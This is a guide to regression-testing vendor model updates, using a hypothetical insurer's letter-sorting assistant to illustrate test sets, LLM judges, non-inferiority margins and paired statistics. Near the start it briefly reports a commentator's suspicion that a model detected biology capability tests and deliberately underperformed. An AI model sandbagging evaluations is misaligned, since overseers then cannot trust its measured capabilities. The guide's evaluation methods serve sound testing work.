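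METR did not have the final version either. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a statement that the early version METR received "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". The early version may have differed in other ways, so before citing an outside result, a reviewer should find out which version the evaluators had and which safeguards were on.

Outside results can also disagree with the vendor's and with each other. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own biology tests as showing very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is possible, but differences in tasks and grading could also explain the disagreement.

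These evaluations focus on dangerous abilities, so the insurer can learn little from them about its letters. They are more useful for choosing a vendor, because they show which vendors' claims have been independently checked. Free Systems' *Model Cards* also helps with that choice by turning the model cards into trading cards, which readers can use to compare the companies' disclosures and find gaps in their safety evidence.

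### What the law entitles users to

The EU's AI Act gives some downstream users a right to information. Under Article 53(1)(b), the vendor of a general-purpose model must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

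- the tasks the model is intended for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, the licence and the release date
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration, such as instructions and tools
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the vendor selected it

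The right belongs to "providers" of AI systems, which include companies that develop a system and put it into service under their own name, even for their own use. An insurer that built its own assistant should qualify, but one that bought a finished assistant from a software company probably does not, and would have to ask that company.

Annex XII does not require vendors to compare a new version with the previous one or list known regressions. Users can still ask for this information by citing the broader duty to explain limitations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also sets a deadline for replies. Vendors that signed its transparency chapter, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to answer downstream providers' requests for necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The insurer has 60 days before the old version is retired,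 so it should send its request in the first week.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Under the law, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must cover the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so developers have some room to treat an update as too small to need a report.

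Both sets of duties are in force in December 2026. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine vendors for breaches since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market when the article took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this extension doesn't cover Opus 4.5 or Opus 5.5, which came out later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but not to customers.

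### Terms to ask for in the contract

Neither law guarantees a notice period or time with both versions, so users have to get these by contract:

- Notice: a fixed number of days before the vendor retires a snapshot or points an alias elsewhere, which the vendor cannot shorten by changing its public policy.
- Overlap: a period in which the old and new versions both run, with enough capacity on the old one for a full comparison.
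- Substitution: an error instead of a redirect when a model is gone, and a label on any response that came from a different model because a filter intervened.
- Change log: dated entries for filters, routing, sampling and the vendor's system prompt as well as for weights.
- Incident notices: a direct message within a fixed time when a fault has degraded outputs, with the dates and the share of requests affected.

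The last term would have helped Anthropic's customers during the serving faults of 2025. With exact dates, an insurer can find the letters it needs to recheck. Vendors will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes, and the insurer could accept same-day notice for those. A small customer may get none of these terms from a large vendor, but it can compare the terms from cloud platforms that resell the model, or put more effort into monitoring.

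### Matching the review to the update

A full review of every change would leave the insurer testing all year. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* addresses the same problem for regulators and vendors. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025. It found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to society, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. (Neither percentage matches a whole number out of 143, so the base was probably some other count.)

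These figures are now dated, and they count kinds of update that could raise risk, not observed harm. They also depend on what vendors chose to announce. The Future Society's proposal based on them is less dated. Under it, updates that add capabilities or features, or bring a model to new platforms, would require a comprehensive assessment. Minor performance improvements would get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements.

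A downstream user can borrow the principle but needs its own categories. A stricter safety filter may benefit society but also block a tenth of an insurer's injury claims. A minor improvement can also cause problems, as it did in 2023 when GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code. The insurer should therefore sort updates by what they change in its own process and how much harm a mistake there would do.

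Three depths of review are probably enough. In a light review, the insurer reads the documents, repairs the harness and reruns its daily set of 25 letters. A standard review adds the full regression test and a search for unexpected changes. A full review also covers security and tool use, and ends in a gradual rollout in which staff approve refunds.

| Kind of change | A mistake costs staff time (sorting) | A mistake reaches a customer (replies) | A mistake moves money (refunds) |
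|---|---|---|---|
| New filter, router or serving software, same snapshot | Light | Light | Standard |
| New API rules or settings, same snapshot | Light | Standard | Standard |
| New snapshot in the same generation | Standard | Standard | Full |
| New generation, product line or vendor | Standard | Full | Full |
| New tools or powers for the model | Standard | Full | Full |

If the documents don't make clear which row an update belongs to, the insurer should use the more demanding one. It should also move up a level if it finds something in the light review that it can't explain. The move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 needs a full review because it is a change of generation and the assistant can issue refunds. If sorting runs as a separate call with no access to the refund tool, that part needs only a standard review, and the insurer can move it to the new model first.

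## Running regression tests on your own tasks

A regression test runs the new version on cases the old version has already handled and checks for answers that got worse. Few teams seem to run one when a vendor retires their model. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 GitHub code changes that appeared to move an application off a retiring OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Only 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, though some teams probably test without writing it down. The usual migration just replaced one model name with another, and 8% of the changes included an edit to a prompt.

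### How updates affected working prompts

Much of the work on regression testing for hosted language models builds on one small study, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), in which five versions of GPT-3.5 labeled online texts as toxic or non-toxic. OpenAI released these versions between March 2022 and September 2023 and had already scheduled four of them for retirement in 2024, so the study is useful for its method, not as a guide to current models.

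The texts were 1,000 reader comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 GitHub discussions between programmers, 74 of them toxic. Ma and colleagues wrote four prompts: a bare instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed description of toxicity, and the bare instruction with two worked examples. They treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer version as an update, which made 80 comparisons across the four prompts and two datasets.

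Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and in most of those it fell by more than 5%. For toxicity detection, the update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the comments by an average of 11.8 points but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. A developer who had heard that the new version was better at detecting toxicity could therefore have adopted it and got much worse results on their own texts.

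Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy rose, the new version still lost at least one correct answer. That figure includes cases with only one lost answer among 1,000, so the kind of answers lost matters more. On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which a moderation tool is meant to catch and which made up only 42.5% of the dataset.

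The accuracy figures for the comments can be misleading. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than the 93.8% scored by the best combination of model and prompt. A version could therefore gain accuracy on this dataset by calling fewer texts toxic, much as the 2023 GPT-4 snapshots could gain accuracy on prime numbers by guessing.

Testing only the borderline cases would save work but miss many regressions. Ma and colleagues ran each text 20 times and found that 63.8% of regressions involved texts on which the model's answer never varied. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested possible warning signs, including confidence and the distance between the two versions' probabilities, in small open-weight models. The best predictor of a regression differed between tasks and between updates.

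Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a similar study on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each model 50 times on 900 public test items covering expert knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following precise instructions. They counted an item as changed only if its share of correct answers moved by at least 20 points and by more than chance would explain. They compared all three pairs of versions on each of the three tests, and in all nine comparisons some items reliably improved and others reliably got worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the score on the instruction test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of its items got worse. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which these models sometimes fail, so a user with mostly easy cases should expect fewer changes.

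They also checked what a single run would have shown. They counted 202 reliable losses across the nine comparisons, but comparing one randomly chosen answer from each version showed a switch from right to wrong in only 87 of them. It also showed that switch in 88 cases that were not reliable losses, eight of which had reliably improved.

Ma and colleagues drew three lessons for users: score slices (meaningful subsets of the cases) instead of single cases or one overall average, test the prompt and the model together, and run each case several times because outputs vary. Later work supports scoring slices. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on two open-weight updates. Llama 3.1 gained 1.6 points overall but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points but got worse at law, so results from one model family would not have shown users of the other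 which subject to check.

### Building the test set

Most of the insurer's test letters should be a random sample of real ones, spread over enough months to include the storm season and the renewal dates. The letters should be left as they arrived, including any scanning errors and missing pages. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a tool that checks whether a string found in someone's code is a password or key. The model could assess the wrong string if another one nearby looked more like a password, and a test set with only one string per example would not have revealed this error. Similarly, the insurer's model could pick the wrong policy in a letter that mentions three.

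Records show what staff did with a letter, which is not always what they should have done. GitHub found that developers closed alerts for many reasons, such as having replaced the key or needing to unblock other work, so a closed alert was not necessarily a false one. A clerk may likewise have sent a complaint to the refunds team because the complaints team was short-staffed. Two clerks should label each test letter independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

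Past failures belong in the test set too, especially those that the insurer has since fixed by changing its prompt, because such a fix may depend on how the old version responded to the prompt. Letters that the old version still gets wrong need separate treatment, because the new version can't do worse on them. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, 163 of the questions that the old version almost always got wrong improved and none got worse. If the insurer filled its test set with unsolved failures, almost any new version would look like an improvement.

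The insurer has to add rare letters on purpose when mistakes on them would be serious. Suppose 1% of its letters report a death. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, so the insurer searches its archive until it has 100. It does the same for legal threats and for refund requests just above the assistant's limit. Staff can write extra letters if the archive runs out, but invented letters are usually tidier than real ones and should be scored separately. The set should also include requests that the assistant should decline, such as a customer asking whether to accept a settlement. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats advice outside a product's purpose as a risk even when the advice is correct.

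The insurer then tags each letter by language, type and the harm a mistake would do. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend grouping tests by risk and giving each group its own pass mark, such as 95% for working code and 100% for valid formatting. The insurer should choose which groups to score separately before it sees any results, because anyone who searches enough small groups afterwards will find one that did badly. Each group also needs enough letters to give a reliable score. Xu and Wu's knowledge test had only four questions on military science, and the score on them fell by 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 while the overall score rose by 2.3.

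Finally, the insurer has to hold some letters back from the people who write its prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio adapts to a new model. Tursio runs a set of tests, rewrites the failing prompts until everything passes, and then runs separate regression tests. This procedure cut the work from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. But prompts rewritten until they pass a set of tests are fitted to those tests, so passing is weak evidence of how they will handle other inputs. The insurer therefore sets aside 300 letters for work on its prompts and keeps another 1,000 for the comparison.

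### Grading the outputs

Code can grade any output that has one right answer. An exact check compares the category with the clerks' label, or the refund with the correct amount. A schema check tests whether the output has the required form, such as a refund request with a policy number, an amount and a reason code. Both checks cost little to run and give the same result every time.

Draft replies are harder to check because many different wordings are acceptable. Simple rules can still catch a wrong claim number or a missing deadline. For the rest, the insurer needs reviewers who answer such letters themselves. They should see the drafts in random order, without knowing which version produced each, and use written criteria to judge whether every statement is true of the customer's policy, whether the reply answers the question, and whether it is fit to send.

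People cannot read ten drafts for each of 1,000 letters, so most teams add an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. The judge should see the policy and the letter, not just a reference answer. When the software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for customer service staff, it compared several automatic graders with human ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge with access to the full source text did best, because the reference answers were sometimes incomplete or wrong.

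Even that judge made many mistakes. On Verint's own test questions it accepted 90.5% of the answers that people had graded correct and also 37.5% of those they had graded wrong. Errors like these shrink the difference between two versions. If *p* is the true share of good answers, *s* the share of good answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of bad ones that it accepts, then:

judge's pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

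With Verint's figures, a version with 90% good answers gets a pass rate of 85.2%, and a version with 80% gets 79.9%. A real loss of ten points looks like a loss of about five. Solving the equation for *p* undoes this:

p = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction is only as good as the estimates of *s* and *f*. Casey and colleagues had human grades for 55 answers from their own test set, and their 90% interval for *f* ran from 19% to 58%. They accounted for this uncertainty when comparing models. They also had to drop a public test set because it produced too few wrong answers to estimate how often the judge would accept one. The insurer could avoid that problem by having staff put errors into some drafts. It should also take the human-graded sample from both versions, since the new version's mistakes may sound more plausible and the judge may accept them more often.

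The judge is itself a model with a version, and a change of judge can look like a change in the model under test. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, always with the same prompts. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of the grades from right to wrong, while moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash did so for 2.3%. (Yu and colleagues describe these as shares of the grades that had been correct. However, exact agreement with human graders fell by more than 20 points in the GPT case, which is only possible if 28.0% is a share of all grades.)

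The insurer should therefore call the judge by a snapshot name and save the judge's prompt and settings. It should not use the old version of its own model as the judge, because that version will be unavailable in 60 days. If it has to replace the judge later, it should check the new judge against the human grades and have it regrade the stored outputs from both versions of the insurer's model. GitHub suggests using a judge mainly to decide which cases people should read. People would review the unclear, disputed and high-stakes cases, along with a sample of those that looked easy.

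### Old prompt or retuned prompt

A prompt that suits one version may not suit the next. In Ma and colleagues' study, when GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from its March to its June 2023 snapshot, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the bare instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the two-example prompt. The detailed description had been the best prompt for the comments on four versions in a row, but on the fifth it scored 8.7 points lower than the two-example prompt.

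Yu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in 2026. GPT-5 Mini agreed with human graders much less often than GPT-4o Mini when the prompt asked for one overall grade, but slightly more often when the prompt broke the task into a list of questions.

The insurer should first test the new version with the old prompt. Only the model has changed, so any difference comes from the update. The test also shows what customers would get if the vendor switched traffic to the new version before the insurer had time to adapt its prompt. But it may understate how well the new version can perform, since the insurer spent months fitting the prompt to the old version. The insurer should then retune the prompt for the new version on the 300 working letters and compare the two versions again.

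If the insurer tests the new version only with the retuned prompt, it can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the prompt. If a vague instruction was rewritten, for example, the old version might have gained just as much. Running the old version with the new prompt would show whether it does, and whether the insurer could go back to the old model without restoring the old prompt.

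Retuning doesn't always help. Verint tried the vendor's prompting advice and two automatic optimisers on one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none of the resulting prompts was clearly better than the original written for Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts from one optimiser raised correctness on Verint's own questions by about seven or eight points, partly because the model declined to answer more often, but brought no gain on a public test set. This was one system with small test sets, so it is weak evidence against retuning in general, but it does suggest limiting the time spent on it. Suppose the insurer also finds no clear gain after a week and keeps its old prompt.

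### Measures besides correctness

An answer can be right and still break the process around it, so the insurer records several other things in the same runs.

Users can score each output twice, once as the harness reads it and once after cleaning up its formatting, because the two scores can lead to different verdicts on an update. On Xu and Wu's instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict rules, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring ignored surface formatting. Verint rejected two candidates because they couldn't reliably produce the XML it needed, and fixed a third by adding examples to the prompt.

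The insurer should count refusals and "I don't know" answers separately from errors, and check whether each was justified. On Verint's own questions, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 11.7% of the time, and its successor, Claude 4.5 Haiku, declined 4.3% of the time. A drop like this is an improvement if the extra answers are right, but the new version may have started guessing.

**Length and style.** A word count shows whether replies have become longer. Verint also searched for phrases it didn't want customers to read, such as "according to", and found them in 7.5% of one model's answers with reasoning mode on, compared with 2.1% with it off.

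**Latency and cost.** Verint dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its median response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model. But the median can hide a larger increase at the high end. On the instruction test, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the 95th percentile rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613. An insurer that checked only the typical letter would miss the few that take much longer and cost much more.

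**Tool calls.** The insurer compares which tools each version calls, how often, in what order and with what values. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports a test on 711 business workflows in which every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than the matching GPT-5.5 configuration. On tasks that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures came from writing a wrong value or from surplus actions, such as creating duplicate records. A second refund for the same claim would be a surplus action of this kind. The model had usually found the right information. Outsiders can't easily check the result because Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, keeps the workflows private.

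Tool calls also complicate the test, because the harness can replay stored results only for lookups that the old version made. If the new version looks up a different record, the harness has no result to return, and the insurer would wrongly count the letter as a failure. The insurer can solve this by running the test on a copy of the customer database, frozen at the date of the recording.

### The insurer's results

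The insurer runs its 1,000 held-back letters ten times on each version and counts a letter as right if most of its runs are right. These are the results for sorting:

| Slice | Letters | Old version right | New version right | Lost | Gained | Compatibility score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 100 | 90 | 83 | 9 | 2 | 0.90 |
| All other letters | 900 | 810 | 832 | 36 | 58 | 0.96 |
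| Whole set | 1,000 | 900 | 915 | 45 | 60 | 0.95 |

The bottom row shows that the new version is better overall. Its accuracy rises from 90.0% to 91.5%, as it gets 60 letters right that the old version got wrong, and 45 wrong that the old version got right. But accuracy on bereavement letters falls from 90%, which matched the old version's overall rate, to 83%. These letters make up a tenth of the test set but account for nine of the 45 new errors, a fifth of the total, and only two of the 60 gains. The next section considers whether nine losses against two gains could be due to chance.

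Weighting the results by real traffic would hide the problem even more. Bereavement letters are 10% of the test set but only 1% of the mail. If the other 900 letters are representative of the remaining 99%, the new version's expected accuracy on live traffic is just over 92%, higher than its score on the test set. That figure is useful for estimating total rework, but not for deciding whether bereaved customers will be treated properly. With 500 bereavement letters a day, the new version would misfile about 45 that the old one filed correctly, and correctly file about ten that the old one misfiled.

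Counting a letter as right when most of its runs are right also hides drops in reliability. A letter that went from ten correct runs out of ten to six still counts as right, although in live use the assistant would misfile four such letters in ten. The insurer should therefore keep the share of correct runs for every letter and list the largest falls. For refunds, a majority is too lenient, and even one wrong payment in ten runs should count as a failure.

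Someone at the insurer then has to read the nine letters that the new version misfiled. GitHub sorts each error by whether it came from the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label. Suppose seven of the nine letters ask the insurer to end a dead relative's policy, and the new version files them under "cancellation". The mistake is understandable, but that category triggers a standard reply urging the customer to stay. Adding a sentence to the prompt might fix this. The insurer would have to test the new prompt on fresh bereavement letters, because it would have written the sentence after reading these nine. It would also have to rerun the other slices to check that the change doesn't cause ordinary cancellations to be misfiled.

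## Setting thresholds and the number of tests

The new version sorted 915 of the insurer's 1,000 letters correctly, against 900 for the old one, but it did worse on bereavement letters. To decide from these counts, the insurer needs an acceptance rule, the written conditions under which it adopts the new version. It has to write the rule before it sees any results.

### Writing the acceptance rule first

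After seeing the results, people can choose a rule that supports the decision they already prefer. A manager who wants to finish the migration can cite the higher total, and one who distrusts the update can cite the worse bereavement letters. They can also choose the statistical test that suits them. Three standard calculations on the bereavement letters give p-values of 0.031, 0.033 and 0.065, so someone who tried all three could report the loss as either significant or not significant.

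The rule should therefore settle:

- the measure, such as the share of letters sorted correctly in most of ten runs, and the prompt
- the number of letters and runs
- the slices that can block adoption on their own
- the largest loss the insurer will accept, overall and on each of those slices
- the statistical test and its confidence level
- what happens if the result is inconclusive

The largest acceptable loss is called the non-inferiority margin. The term comes from medicine, where a new treatment can be useful even if it works no better than the old one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The protocol set a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference in the main outcome was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the lighter treatment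 met the margin.

The insurer can base its margin on how much work mistakes create. If accuracy across all letters falls by one percentage point, the model misfiles 500 more letters a day. If a clerk needs three minutes to redirect each one, that adds 25 hours of work a day, and the insurer might decide that this is the most it can absorb. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a substantive reason like this instead of picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) advises a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human check, as with refunds.

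Official guidance leaves the thresholds and the number of tests to the user. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the EU that works on AI testing, tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to weigh the number of test items and runs against their budget. It does not cover how to interpret results.

If the insurer picked its margin after seeing the results, it could always pick one that the new version passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its own data, but only to show which effects the data rule out. When such a margin is too wide to defend, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

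### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can hardly ever show that a new version is significantly worse, so the lack of a significant result is a poor reason to adopt it. Suppose the insurer tried only 20 letters, and the new version lost four that the old one got right and gained one. The score would fall from 18 to 15, a loss of 15 percentage points, but the p-value would be 0.375. If the insurer rejected only versions that tested significantly worse, it would adopt this one even though it could be much worse.

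*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates how often two rules would accept a harmful new version in a simple case. The new version is truly 20 points worse, the user will tolerate a loss of 5 points, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. A rule that blocks a version only when the test proves harm would accept this one about 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a non-inferiority rule.

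The non-inferiority rule assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse than the old one unless the test data show otherwise. The insurer calculates a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy (new minus old) and checks that its lower end is above minus the margin. A small, noisy test gives a wide interval, which usually fails this check.

### The paired comparison

Both versions sorted the same letters, so the insurer can compare them letter by letter. The letters that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, leaving 60 gained and 45 lost:

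difference = (60 − 45) / 1,000 = 0.015

standard error = √[((60 + 45)/1,000 − 0.015²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0102

95% interval = 0.015 ± 1.96 × 0.0102

The gain is 1.5 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to +3.5. The interval includes zero, so the insurer can't claim that the new version sorts better. But the lower end is above −1, so the new version passes a margin of 1 point.

It would have failed if the insurer had treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of letters. The standard error would then have been about 1.3 points and the lower end of the interval −1.04. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the paired comparison a "free" reduction in noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

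The insurer should also report how much the verdict depends on the margin. Here the new version would pass with any margin above about 0.5 points. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points for compressed coding models and reports that its main verdicts would be the same with any margin from 2.6 to 3.1.

An interval also has to match what the user wants to measure. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI testing. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different sample would have given a different score. The insurer cares about accuracy on next month's letters, so it needs the wider interval, which is the one calculated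 above.

### When two tests disagree

On the 100 bereavement letters, the new version failed nine that the old version passed and passed two that the old version failed, so the pass rate fell by 7 points. The same formula gives an interval from −13.4 to −0.6 points, which excludes zero and suggests a real loss.

The exact test uses only the 11 letters that changed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The chance of nine or more losses in 11 tosses is 67/2,048, or 0.033. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.065, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. (Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the one-sided version, without the doubling, because they look only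 for losses.)

The two results conflict because the interval relies on a smooth bell curve, which approximates 11 coin tosses poorly. The exact p-value can take only a few values, such as 0.012 for ten losses and one gain and 0.065 for nine losses and two gains, with none in between. With so few changes, the interval overstates the evidence, while the exact test is cautious.

Neither result helps the new version pass. Suppose the insurer set a margin of 3 points for bereavement letters, or 15 a day. The interval extends well below and well above −3, so the data don't show whether the loss is acceptable. The insurer can fix this by testing more letters. If the true rates were 9% lost and 2% gained, 300 letters would show about 27 losses and six gains, and the exact p-value for those counts would be 0.0003.

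The insurer should fix the size of this second test in advance and judge it on fresh letters alone. If it kept adding letters until the result looked good, it would eventually get a pass by luck.

### How many letters a margin requires

Miller gives a formula for the number of cases in a paired test. For a new version that is truly as good as the old one, it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / m²

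Here v is the share of cases that change in either direction, and m is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of passing. If 10.5% of letters change, as in the insurer's test, a margin of 1 point requires 7.85 × 0.105 / 0.01², or about 8,200 letters.

| Margin | Extra misfiled letters a day at the margin | Letters for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
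| 1 point | 500 | 8,200 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 3 points | 1,500 | 920 |
| 5 points | 2,500 | 330 |

With only 1,000 letters, an equally good version would pass the 1-point margin about 16% of the time. The insurer's new version passed because it scored 1.5 points higher, but a version that was truly that much better would still have failed about one time in three. The insurer should do this calculation before testing. If it can't afford 8,200 labelled letters, it can accept a wider margin or a high risk of rejecting a good version.

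The most important slices are often the smallest, so it is harder to gather enough cases for a strict margin. About 11% of the bereavement letters changed, so a margin of 3 points requires a sample of about 960 letters. The insurer receives 500 a day and could collect enough in two days, but its clerks would have to label them all. For a rarer kind of letter, the insurer might have to keep a person in charge of those letters instead.

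Replies graded by an LLM judge need even more cases. A judge as error-prone as Verint's makes a real difference appear only about 53% as large as it is. Correcting for this nearly doubles the standard error, so the same margin requires roughly 3.6 times as many cases. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates increases that number further.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping test cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a small Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness, and found 5,604 on which its score never varied. Removing these cut the test set to about half its size but kept 86% of the questions whose score changed when they compressed the model. This worked for compressed copies of one model, but it is risky for a new version. In the GPT-3.5 study described earlier, almost two-thirds of regressions came from texts on which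 the old version's answer had never varied.

### Repeated runs and related letters

Running each letter ten times doesn't turn 1,000 letters into 10,000 cases. Miller divides the noise in a score into two parts. One comes from which questions are in the test, and the other from the model's varying answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

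where K is the number of runs per question and n the number of questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would bring it only to about 6.6, so after ten runs the money is better spent on more questions.

Tasks differ in how much scores vary between questions and how much they vary between runs of the same question. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. On the first, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, their results varied more from run to run, so more runs would help more with that set.

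Lowering the temperature also makes answers vary less, but Miller advises against it unless the model will run at that setting in production. At a lower temperature, a model may always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. This widens the spread in scores between questions, which triples in one of Miller's examples.

Ten correct runs on a letter don't show that the model files it reliably either. A model that misfiles a letter once in every 20 runs still has a 60% chance of getting ten right in a row. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimated models' reliability over 60 runs from only five. Treating each task separately gave average errors of 13 to 15 points. First estimating how success rates were spread across all the tasks cut the errors to between 1.4 and 6.6 points.

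Letters can also be related to each other. A customer may write three times about one claim, or a law firm may send the same template for 40 clients. If the new version misreads one of these letters, it will probably misread the others, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated letters. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, in three steps:

1. For each letter, take its result (+1 for a gain, −1 for a loss, 0 for no change) and subtract the average result.
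2. Add up these values within each group of related letters, and square each group's total.
3. Add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of letters.

On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For the insurer, a much smaller correction would be enough to make the new version fail the 1-point margin. If its 1,000 letters were really 500 pairs that always changed together, the interval would run from −1.3 to +4.3.

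### Checking many slices

Suppose the insurer also checks 20 slices for losses and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. If nothing has changed and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of slices, so a slice raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Holm's method uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value, then 0.05/19 for the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, allowing a few in order to find more real losses. When *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in test data, Holm and Bonferroni flagged almost the same ones, while Benjamini–Hochberg found more but with many more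 false alarms.

All these corrections make real losses harder to find. In simulations with 15 to 1,000 cases, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured an average power of 21% for Bonferroni, 22% for Holm and 26% for Benjamini–Hochberg. A small slice may have too few cases to trigger an alarm at all. If eight letters in a slice changed and all eight were losses, the exact p-value would be 0.008, which is above the 0.0025 threshold.

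Kübler and colleagues offer another way to check whether the worst slice is worse than chance would explain. A program simulates a coin toss for every changed letter and records the worst result in any slice, after adjusting for slice size. It repeats this thousands of times, and the insurer counts how often chance alone produced a slice as bad as the real one.

Correcting for the number of tests can also make it easier for a bad version to pass review. If the insurer blocks a version only when harm is proven, checking more slices makes the threshold stricter and harm on each slice harder to prove.

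Non-inferiority tests don't have this problem if the new version has to pass on every slice. A version that is unacceptable on bereavement letters has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that slice's test, however many other slices there are. But each added slice makes it more likely that a good version will be rejected. If a version as good as the current one has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent slices, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. The insurer should therefore give a few critical slices their own margins and enough letters that a good version is likely to pass, and use the other slices only to decide which letters people should read and where to test again.

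### Rare failures

For some mistakes, such as paying the same refund twice, the insurer wants to see no failures at all. But a test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/n, so after 300 runs without a failure the bound is about 1%. If the failure could occur with any letter, that would mean up to 500 failures a day.

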